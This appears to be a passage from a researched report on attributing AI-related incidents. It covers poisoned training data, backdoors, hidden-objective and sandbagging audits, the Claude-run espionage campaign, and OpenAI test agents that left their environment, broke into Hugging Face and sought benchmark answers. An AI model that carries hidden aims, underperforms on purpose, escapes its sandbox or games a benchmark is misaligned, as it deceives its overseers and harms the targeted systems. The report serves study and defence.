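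Other war games leave out uncertainty about the culprit. In its 2017 exercise on critical infrastructure, the Naval War College told players who was behind every attack. Its *Navy Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game Report* (2017) acknowledges this simplification.

Surveys can vary the level of doubt more cleanly, though the respondents are not officials in a crisis. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) presented 2,025 Americans with pairs of hypothetical attacks. In a typical pair, according to Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), there might be a 70% chance that China was responsible for one attack and a 40% chance that Britain was responsible for the other. Support for retaliation fell as certainty fell, but the effect also depended on the suspect and on the respondent's party. People seem to apply different cutoffs to different countries,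 which the model allows because y can vary by attacker.

Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, studied deniable attacks, in which the attacker can disclaim responsibility even if the victim knows the truth. They asked US military cadets how they would respond to cyberattacks or attacks by armed proxies. Deniability made the cadets more likely to favour escalation, but the responses they chose were less intense. If a state could pass off its attack as an AI incident, it would have another way to deny responsibility, but the cadets' answers suggest that it might still face retaliation.

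## 2017–2026: telling poisoned data from ordinary error in analysis tools

A government deciding whether to retaliate depends on its intelligence analysts, who now use AI tools for some of their work. In April 2017 the US Defense Department set up Project Maven to identify objects in drone footage with machine learning. The same year, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg showed in *BadNets* that whoever trains an image-recognition model can build a hidden fault into it. Their road-sign model worked normally on ordinary signs but classified a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed-limit sign.

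Suppose an analyst uses a tool built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Every morning the tool produces a list of what has changed, based on image reports, intercepted messages and news. Tuesday's list includes a missile unit that has left its base for a site near the border, and the analyst passes the warning on. At noon a new satellite image shows all the launchers still in their sheds.

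### Seven possible causes

Cloud may have hidden the base overnight, and the tool treated the missing data as an empty base. Or the first snow of winter may have made the launchers look unlike anything in the training pictures, which engineers call drift. The model may also have generated a false report of movement, which most people call hallucination and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls confabulation.

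Someone may instead have set out to change the tool's output by planting false sightings on websites it reads, or by putting misleading text in the model's training data long before. Both are called data poisoning. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as reporting a movement whenever a document contains a certain phrase. Finally, the model may mislead without anyone directing it to, because training left it with an aim that a false report helps achieve.

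Most of the tests involve rerunning the tool, so the analyst should first save the question, the documents the tool used, the model version and the settings.

| Cause | Test | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the data | Add the missing image and rerun | The false report disappears |
| Shift from training conditions | Try other snowy sites where the answer is known | Similar errors at sites nobody would bother to target |
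| Fabrication by the model | Check the claim against every document the tool read, and rerun many times | No document supports it, and the answers vary |
| False material in the sources | Rerun on clean sources | The claim disappears with the suspect documents |
| Poisoned training data | Cut off live sources, compare an independent model, retrain without the suspect data | The bias survives without live sources, is absent from the other model and ends after retraining |
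| Backdoor | Change the input piece by piece and search for triggers | One word or phrase switches the behaviour on and off |
| Model misleading on its own account | Examine its internal activity and audit it for hidden aims | Signs that the model had the right answer and gave another, in a pattern that serves an aim |

Training data also has a cutoff date, often months before anyone uses the model. Poisoned training data could give the tool a lasting tendency, such as trusting a particular news agency too much, but it could not supply a false detail about an event last night. A false date or location for such an event therefore points first to the live sources or to fabrication by the model.

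### The Pravda network

The best-documented dispute over these causes concerns the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Moscow-based network had spread. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods 33% of the time. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* adds that they debunked the story in 48% of answers and were inconclusive in 18%.

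Sadeghi and Blachez concluded that the network was deliberately targeting AI models, a tactic now called LLM grooming. They cited John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who had told Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". His speech is evidence of intent, but it does little to show that the effort worked, because propagandists have reasons to exaggerate their influence.

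*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, offered another explanation: data voids, or topics that reliable sources barely cover, so a search turns up whatever else exists. On 22 April 2025, the researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, in most cases while warning that the claim was unverified or disputed.

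Almost all the citations appeared in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that successful grooming would have produced such citations across all kinds of questions. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for using obscure ones designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards.

Their explanation covers why the chatbots picked up the false stories, but not why the stories were published. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many data voids, whether or not anyone plans it. The audit also used the chatbots' ordinary web versions, which can search as they answer, so it could not separate what a model found by searching from what it had learned in training. Alyukov and colleagues could not rule out hallucination either, but they thought it unlikely because different chatbots gave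 the same false answers and none invented web addresses.

Later studies show how much the result depends on the questions. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Even when the questions came from Russian propaganda, fewer than 10% of the answers matched Kremlin narratives, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) used only questions from known data voids. Two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers, though they often added a caveat. An intelligence analyst's questions are probably closer to GDI's than to the public's, since few reliable outlets report the movements of a single missile unit.

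Thin coverage is only part of the explanation, however. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO-accredited research centre, examined 18,263 answers about Latvia's parliamentary election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states, compared with 4.0% of those in Latvian. Such citations were most common on well-documented topics, where coverage should not be thin. The Pravda network supplied only 1% of them, and most of the rest came from open Russian state media and institutions. Exposure to such sources did not increase before the vote, so the researchers mainly blamed the way AI assistants choose sources. The missile analyst could easily check an answer by asking the same question in another language.

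GDI also reran questions on cleaner sources by blocking 191 sites from Claude's searches. The number of answers where those sites turned up fell from 30 out of 34 to 1, but about as many answers agreed with the false claim as before (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). The sample is too small to settle much, but copies of a story on other sites could produce this result. An analyst who removes one suspect website and still gets the false report therefore cannot yet blame the model.

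Varying answers do not prove that a model invented a claim. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, and the answers ranged from finding no evidence of it to stating it as fact. Russia's defence ministry had made the claim, so the model had not invented it.

### Poison in the training data

Planting text in training data takes longer than planting a news story. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned samples as models get larger. Researchers had previously thought that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would have put the largest models out of reach. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging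 from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns).

The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. Adding 100 documents had no effect. With 250, models of every size wrote normally until the trigger phrase appeared, then produced gibberish. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

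This result does not show that 250 documents could make a tool misplace a missile unit. Gibberish is easy to teach and easy to notice. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, in which a trigger switched a model from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

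An outsider would also have to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that an attacker could do this by commenting on web pages. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments. Text extraction kept 72% of the planted comments, and the filters that developers use to clean their data let through 5.5% of those. Multiplying the three gives 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which could be done with automated commenting.

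Graf and colleagues then trained small models on planted claims that favoured one company over a rival. The models picked up the bias, but the training that turned them into assistants removed much of it, leaving about 40% of the effect in the smallest model and less than 15% in one eleven times as large. If that pattern holds for the far larger models in use, a planted bias would be harder to preserve than the 250-document result suggests.

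The most direct test for poisoned training data is to remove the suspect material and retrain. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues partly automated this in *Poison Forensics* (2022). Their program started from a wrong answer and sorted the training data into clusters. It ruled out clusters whose removal did not make the model less likely to make that mistake, and repeated the process until only the suspected poison remained. On image and malware classifiers, over 98% of the items it flagged were poisoned, and it found more than 96% of the poison.

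The method needs the complete training data, which the maker of a commercial language model may not share, and running the method on trillions of words would be expensive. A cheaper option is to compare the tool with a model that never saw the suspect material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, describes a language model whose developers removed the Pravda network's websites from its training data. If that model makes the same mistake as the tool without access to live sources, the network's articles are probably not to blame.

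Comparing two models works less well when both learned from the same web pages, because they may agree only because they share a bad source. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that common training datasets contained text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. When they trained an open model on more of this text, its answers about Chinese leaders and institutions became more favourable.

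The Chinese case also shows that identifying the data that influenced a model does not establish a motive. Governments mostly control their media to influence people, and one of the researchers, Brandon Stewart, told Princeton SPIA (2026) that the effect on AI models is sometimes unintentional. To call the effect data poisoning, investigators would need evidence that someone meant to change a model's output.

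### Searching for a backdoor

Some backdoors are impossible to find with any practical test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proved this using digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce. A backdoored model can behave normally unless its input carries a valid signature, so investigators who can only query the model would have to forge one to trigger the backdoor.

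Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to hide a backdoor from investigators who can inspect the finished model and its training data. They proved this only for certain simpler models that first randomly transform their input, not for large language models. Both proofs assume that standard cryptography is secure and that the attacker trained the model or at least controlled the random numbers used in training.

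Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only plant data is in a weaker position. If ordinary training on poisoned examples can teach a model to recognise a trigger, investigators with as many labelled examples can learn the same rule by running the same training. In experiments on four language models, every backdoor that worked for the attacker could be recovered.

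Investigators would still need the examples, and after one false missile report they would have at most one. But Kaneko's result makes it important to know who could have planted the backdoor. If a foreign state seeded the web with poisoned text, investigators could in principle reconstruct the trigger. They might not be able to if a corrupt contractor trained the tool, so failing to find a trigger does little to clear the contractor.

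The searches have had mixed results. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner, which needs no prior knowledge of the trigger, flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models and none of 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). On those figures, a clean model is about eight times as likely to pass the scan as a poisoned one. The scanner gets a model to repeat poisoned examples it has memorised. It can therefore find only backdoors that came from poisoned data, as *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) points out.

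Passing a scan is much weaker evidence that a model is clean if the poison has no trigger phrase. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports testing a released trigger scanner on 18 models that gave biased answers to a whole type of task. The scanner flagged none of them, and their median score was slightly less suspicious than the clean models' median. The text it extracted from each of the 18 did contain fragments of the biased content, so a person reading it might have noticed something wrong.

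*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared methods of searching for a backdoor's trigger, using about 800 models built with backdoors. Three methods that gradually adjusted a phrase to provoke bad behaviour never found the planted trigger, only phrases that broke the model's safety rules in general. Trying about 24,000 candidates one by one did identify the trigger wherever the backdoor worked, but the researchers had included the real trigger among the candidates. Investigators could try every word in a model's vocabulary, but not every possible phrase, topic or style of writing.

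Unlike these researchers, the missile analyst has the saved input that produced the false report. If a backdoor caused the report, the trigger should be in that input, and deleting one piece at a time may reveal it. Deleting a planted news story would also make the report disappear, so the analyst should then insert the suspect text into unrelated documents. A trigger should still work there, while a false story about one missile unit should have no effect on reports about another.

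A model's internal activity can provide further evidence. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break this activity into separate features, to examine models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not always control the language switch. A suspicious feature is therefore a reason to experiment further, for example by suppressing it and checking whether the false report stops.

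### Auditing a model for hidden aims

A model that misleads because of its own hidden aim is the hardest cause to establish, because there may be no planted document or trigger to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested whether investigators could uncover such an aim. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that grade AI answers, and to avoid admitting it. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its aim. Three had access to its internal workings and training data and identified the aim, while the fourth could only question the model and did not.

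An intelligence agency that rents a commercial model may be in the same position as the team that failed, unless the developer helps. The successful audits may also have been easier than a real case, because the researchers had installed the aim partly through training documents that the teams could search. An aim that arose by accident might leave no such documents.

A later exercise, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), had less encouraging results. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately performed below their ability under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Further training often restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the other models too, which made them look as if they had also been underperforming deliberately.

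Investigators would want more evidence than the false statement in the missile report. If the model's internal activity showed that it had registered the launchers in their sheds, ignorance would become a less likely explanation. Investigators would also need a pattern, such as false reports appearing mainly when the falsehoods helped the model reach some goal. Even then, a contractor or foreign agent could have trained that goal into the model, so investigators would have to examine its training history to tell a misaligned AI from a sabotaged one.

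### What agencies have made public

Official guidance concentrates on keeping records before anything goes wrong. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, covers risks from the data supply chain, malicious changes to data, and drift. It recommends recording where data came from and using hashes and digital signatures to detect changes. These measures would let the analyst's agency quickly check whether anyone had altered a stored image report, but they would not expose a news story that was false when it arrived.

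NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access, and discusses the limits of known defences. The classification helps investigators work out who could have carried out a particular kind of poisoning, but the document does not provide a procedure for deciding what caused one false report.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, started a programme called TrojAI in 2019 to find backdoors in finished AI models. NIST ran the programme's public tests. In 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, announced a pilot scheme to accredit AI models.

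There appears to be no public account of which tests agencies run on their analysts' tools, how often those tools make mistakes, or whether any agency has found a poisoned one. Outsiders therefore have little basis for estimating, before examining the false missile report, how likely it is that poisoning caused it. An agency that counts its tools' ordinary errors could make a better estimate, but it would still miss any poisoning it had recorded as an ordinary error.

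## 2025: an AI-run spying campaign and a rehearsal of a rogue AI attack

A government agency that rents an AI model usually cannot see what other customers do with it, but the company that runs the model can. In November 2025 the American company Anthropic used its own records to describe a spying campaign in which its model, Claude, had done most of the hacking. Anthropic blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Earlier that year RAND, an American research organisation, had rehearsed an attack by AI agents that nobody controlled, in which officials might suspect China.

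### What the developer could see

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the users, whom the company labelled GTG-1002, targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

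People chose the targets and built the software that ran the campaign. Copies of Claude then looked for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each intrusion campaign.

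This was misuse, because people picked the victims and approved each escalation. Anthropic could see that from the instructions they gave the AI, but a victim would have struggled to establish it. The victim would have seen fast, methodical intrusions with common open-source tools, which an agent acting without instructions could also have produced.

The operators delayed detection by disguising their purpose and their connections. Anthropic's systems include classifiers trained to recognise suspicious requests and rules that search for known patterns. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told Congress that an automated system had triggered a human investigation within two weeks of the first confirmed attack (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Over the next ten days, staff traced the campaign,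 banned accounts and warned victims.

The investigators inferred from the pace that Claude was working largely by itself. At the peak of the attack, it made thousands of requests, often several a second. Anthropic first reported thousands of requests per second and corrected the figure a day later, but Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* repeated the error after the December hearing. A second clue was that Claude took in a lot of data and produced little text, so it was probably analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a reader.

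Scanning a network sends traffic to it, so the victims' security teams could have noticed the scans, though not the plan behind them. Lee is therefore only partly right to argue that the teams could not see the opening stages, which took place inside Anthropic's service.

Anthropic's view had gaps too. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems under attack, explains in *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* that each request looked like routine security work and that the intrusion was apparent only when the requests were viewed in sequence. It warns that a more careful group could spread its requests over several AI providers, so that each would see only some of them. Egan and Nie point out that Anthropic caught this campaign only because it happened on a platform that the company's own staff monitor for abuse.

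### The evidence for naming China

Anthropic's full report attributed the campaign to China without giving evidence. The accompanying summary expressed "high confidence" but did not define the phrase. The reasons came out later, in an interview and then in Graham's testimony.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave several of them in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets suited the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Its members mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently did nothing on one Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence he could not disclose. In December, Graham added that the operators stopped for lunch,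 and that the network the group used to hide its connections had yielded technical evidence.

The infrastructure could be the strongest of these clues, as it was after the cyberattack on the 2018 Winter Olympics. But Anthropic has not publicly identified the servers, so outsiders cannot tell whether they belonged to one group or were available to many.

The working hours are easier to fake, and the record of them is short. If the logs run only from the first confirmed attack to the end of the ten-day investigation, they contain three or four weekends. The hours are more useful as further evidence that the campaign had human operators, since software does not need lunch breaks and the pauses probably reflect the schedules of the people approving Claude's work.

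Sorting files by intelligence value looks more like spying than ordinary theft, and Anthropic also found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams. But the group could still be a private business. Just Security describes China's state-affiliated hacking groups as essentially businesses that break into many organisations and sell what they find to government and commercial customers. Such a group might be loosely "state-sponsored" without its hacking legally counting as an act of the Chinese state.

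Anthropic also stressed how sophisticated and well resourced the group was, but its later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), warns that sophistication is no longer a reliable signal of who is behind an operation. By then, every kind of attacker the company had investigated, down to lone individuals, was using AI in much the same way as GTG-1002. The later report also calls the 2025 campaign "suspected state-sponsored", which is weaker than the original wording.

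MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, refers to a "likely China nexus". Gabbard (2026), the US director of national intelligence, did not mention the campaign when she presented the annual threat assessment to senators in March 2026. Her example of AI in hacking was an extortion case from August 2025, and she named no country. The omission is weak evidence that US intelligence agencies had doubts, since they leave things out for many reasons.

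Some politicians were less cautious. At the December hearing, less than five weeks after Anthropic's disclosure, Representative Seth Magaziner said that the Chinese government had just launched the first known AI-powered cyberattack on the United States, and asked why Washington was selling China advanced chips. He was using Anthropic's judgment, which was based on unpublished evidence, to argue about trade policy.

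### What critics found missing

China rejected the accusation the day after Anthropic made it. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, the ministry's transcript, Lin says he is not familiar with the specifics and calls such accusations groundless. The denial is almost no help to investigators, because a guilty government would have issued it too. But security researchers with no reason to defend Beijing also complained about the lack of evidence.

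Their main objection was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise for other organisations to search for. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* pointed out that, without these, defenders could not find out whether they had been victims. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) noted that the company had not identified the 30 targets either, so nobody could ask them what they had seen. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, wanted to know which tasks the AI had actually sped up and how often people had to step in.

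The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* contrasts Anthropic's paper with a report that the security company Volexity had published a month earlier. Volexity's report included indicators for a suspected China-linked group that it believed was using language models. Volexity had no access to the models, so it inferred their use from the group's nonsensical decisions and the tempo and variety of its campaigns. Anthropic had direct evidence of the AI's part but published almost nothing that outsiders could use to check who was responsible.

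Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies and research laboratories. Private sharing would help those organisations protect themselves, but it does not let independent researchers test the claim about China. Anthropic did publish indicators with its September 2026 report.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought a Chinese state group would have built something in-house rather than use an American model whose owner was likely to notice. She suggested that the hackers wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. Graham's simpler explanation was that they used an American model because it was the best available. His account fits better with the hackers' efforts to hide.

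It also suited Anthropic, since Graham was arguing in the same testimony for limits on chip exports to China. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the company of frightening people so that governments would regulate its open-source competitors out of existence. Anthropic's interest in the conclusion is a good reason to ask for evidence that others can check, though it doesn't make the conclusion wrong.

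### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had to advise the president without a log of human instructions like the one GTG-1002 left. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, held over two months from spring 2025. Each was a two-hour discussion designed for ten to sixteen players, who played senior members of the US National Security Council. A facilitator played the national security adviser.

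In the first turn, the players learned of a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the country, and similar attacks were under way around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. The players had to discuss likely culprits and recommend a response.

The second turn was set a week later. The players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew what they wanted, so they were certainly misaligned but not necessarily hostile.

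In the first turn, the players' advice depended heavily on whom they suspected.

| Suspected culprit | Response the players favoured | Role for China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act assertively to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Adversary |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| An AI agent acting alone | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Urgently needed partner |

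The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly mobilise its forces against China around Taiwan while asking Beijing for deep cooperation on securing networks. The responses to terrorists and to an AI agent conflict much less, because both call for China's help. Ruling out China would therefore have removed most of the difficulty, even without identifying the attacker.

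That assumes China and an uncontrolled AI are separate suspects. If a Chinese agency had launched the agents and then lost control of them, Washington would have needed help from the government it blamed. The announcement in the second turn does not address this possibility, because it identifies the machines but not who built or deployed them.

In Harding's crisis games, doubt about the culprit made players slower and more tentative. Smith and colleagues, however, observed that players who did not know whether more attacks were coming leaned towards aggressive and preventive action, even if it would be disruptive. A real government would probably feel pressure towards both caution and aggression at once.

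The players also looked for attribution-agnostic responses, which would be worth taking whoever or whatever had caused the incident. They proposed strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

### What the players wanted built

Players in every run wanted the government to be able to analyse and attribute AI-enabled attacks quickly. This meant tracing an agent to its origin or owner and working out whether an attack was deliberate or an accident. Some wanted to capture copies of the AI model for study. Players were unsure whether the government should build this capability itself or rely on AI companies, which employ most of the experts. Either way, investigators would need information from the owners of the affected networks.

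They also wanted ways to shut down selected machines without shutting down everything. The government would first need to know which systems were in use and which were most vulnerable, and would need manufacturers, some of them abroad, to cooperate. Some players suggested physical off switches, in case an attacker had taken over the software. Participants in two runs raised concerns about security and civil rights if such switches became common.

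Other requests assumed that the attack would succeed. Players asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care, for communications that an AI could not have compromised, and for ways to deter other states from exploiting the chaos. In the second turn they looked for ways to counterattack, from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They also wanted a back channel to Beijing for this kind of emergency, similar to the one for AI incidents that Washington announced in September 2026.

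They disagreed about what to tell the public. Some thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, but others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

The exercise does not show whether officials could recognise an AI attack. Smith and colleagues did not measure how accurate the players' suspicions were, and the players did not receive the forensic evidence needed for a fair test. After a week, the players learned the answer from a script, with a certainty that investigators rarely have. They had also joined a series of exercises about advanced AI, which presumably made an AI culprit easier to imagine than it would normally be.

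The four runs had only 50 players. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The organisers made small changes to the scenario between runs, and the findings come from note-takers' records of the discussions rather than from votes. The findings are good evidence that experienced people see a conflict between the responses, but they don't reliably show how often a real government would choose each one.

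### A decision table with invented losses

The losses below illustrate the players' dilemma. They are invented and do not come from RAND. In this example, either a foreign state or an AI agent acting alone caused the attack. A higher number means more total damage from the attack and the response.

| Response | Loss if the state is guilty | Loss if an AI agent did it | Expected loss at even odds |
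|---|---|---|---|
| Confront the state | 20 | 200 | 110 |
| Cooperate with the state | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| Harden and isolate systems first | 50 | 40 | 45 |

Confronting an innocent state is the worst outcome, because it risks a war and drives away a partner while the agent spreads. Cooperating with a guilty state is also harmful, because it gives the attacker time and perhaps access. A government that hardens its defenses first protects and isolates its systems while investigators keep working.

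If p is the probability that the state is guilty, the expected losses are:

- Confront: 20p + 200(1 − p) = 200 − 180p
- Cooperate: 100p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 90p
- Harden first: 50p + 40(1 − p) = 40 + 10p

If p is the probability that a state is guilty, hardening first beats cooperation when 40 + 10p is less than 10 + 90p, which means p is above 0.375. It beats confrontation when 40 + 10p is less than 200 − 180p, which means p is below about 0.84. Hardening first is therefore the best choice when p is between about 0.38 and 0.84.

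If investigators initially thought a state and an AI were equally likely to be responsible, confronting the state would become the best choice only if the evidence were more than 5.3 times as likely under state guilt as under the AI explanation. Cooperation would be justified once the evidence was 1.7 times as likely under the AI explanation. The thresholds differ mainly because confronting the wrong party carries a loss of 200.

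The table also shows the value of attribution. At even odds, a government that hardens first has an expected loss of 45. If it could learn the culprit at once and with certainty, it would confront a guilty state or cooperate with an innocent one, and its expected loss would fall by 30, to 15. This helps to explain why RAND's players wanted attribution so badly.

Smith and colleagues report that the players used the term "no-regret" for steps that made sense whoever was responsible. The term is too generous in this table, because a government that hardens first loses 30 more than it would have with the best response, whoever is guilty. That is still much less than the regret from cooperating with an attacker (80) or confronting an innocent state (190). Hardening would be closer to a no-regret step if the government could confront or cooperate at the same time, as it often could.

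A stronger objection is that delay does harm and isolating systems is disruptive. Cutting off a data centre can halt work at the hospitals and banks that depend on it. RAND's players expected serious side effects from their emergency measures but could not estimate them, and they doubted the government could carry out a large shutdown. Waiting may also weaken deterrence if other states learn that uncertainty protects them.

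If the loss from hardening first is 10 higher than the table assumes, whoever is guilty, hardening first is best only when p is between 0.50 and about 0.79. If the loss is about 26 higher, hardening first is never best, and the government should choose between confrontation and cooperation straight away, with the dividing line at a p of about 0.70.

Delay may be especially harmful if an AI agent is copying itself. Suppose the loss from hardening first when an AI is responsible rises from 40 to 80, because the agent keeps spreading while Washington waits to call Beijing. Hardening first is then the best choice only if the probability that Beijing is responsible is between about 0.58 and 0.80. Even if Beijing is as likely as not to be the attacker, Washington should still cooperate with it at once.

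## July 2026: tracing the AI intruder at Hugging Face

A script told RAND's players that nobody controlled the AI agents attacking them. In July 2026 investigators had to establish much the same thing about a real intrusion at Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to use. The intruders were AI agents running on models from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI was testing how well the models could exploit software flaws, and the agents left their test environment to find answers to the benchmark, the set of problems on which OpenAI was scoring them.

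Hugging Face soon recognised that AI agents had broken in, but it could not tell whose they were until OpenAI contacted it about stolen passwords.

### Who knew what on each day

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, mostly over a weekend. The company uses language models to sort its security alerts, and it discovered the break-in through a combination of alerts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the discovery only to "earlier this week", which probably means Monday the 13th. By the time it published, the company had removed the intruder, replaced the affected credentials and reported the break-in to law enforcement.

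In August OpenAI published a technical report that gives its side of the timeline.

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents break in; staff detect and stop them | Unaware that its agents are attacking another company |
| 16 July | Announces that an AI agent system broke in, model unknown | Has not connected the breach with its own tests |
| 17 July | Hears from OpenAI, one of its customers | Asks whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
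| 19 July | Still does not know whose agents they were | Gets an alert about unusual activity in its research systems, but sees no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found | Finds Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, calls, and recognises the link |
| 21 July | Says it believes OpenAI had no malicious intent | Announces that its models were responsible |

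OpenAI's first announcement, on 21 July, was less clear about this order of events. It said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally (OpenAI, 2026). That was true of the alert on 19 July, but the team did not yet know that the agents had attacked Hugging Face. Security Affairs relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's post. According to the links page skybrian, an OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not describe them. OpenAI's own report later agreed with Reuters about the timing.

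The match came about a week after the discovery of the break-in, faster than any of the government accusations from 2014 to 2026 described earlier. But those governments were accusing adversaries that had tried to hide, whereas OpenAI found the evidence in its own systems and came forward.

### What the victim's logs showed

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events, which showed thousands of actions spread across many short-lived computing environments. The software directing these actions looked like a framework for security research. This was good evidence that the intrusion was automated, but it did not identify the intruder's owner, since anyone can run such a framework.

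On 16 July Hugging Face guessed that the model might have been a jailbroken hosted model (a commercial one that someone had tricked into ignoring its safety rules) or an unrestricted open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run). In both cases, the company assumed that the attacker wanted to break into Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, still assumed so in an interview published on 20 July. He told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that his staff had probably caught the attack before "the initiating humans" got involved.

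That assumption was wrong, though it was reasonable given that people had been behind earlier AI-run attacks, such as the one Anthropic reported in 2025. The intrusion came from an OpenAI test that had gone wrong. OpenAI was running its own models with reduced safeguards, so nobody had needed to jailbreak them, and nobody had chosen Hugging Face as a target.

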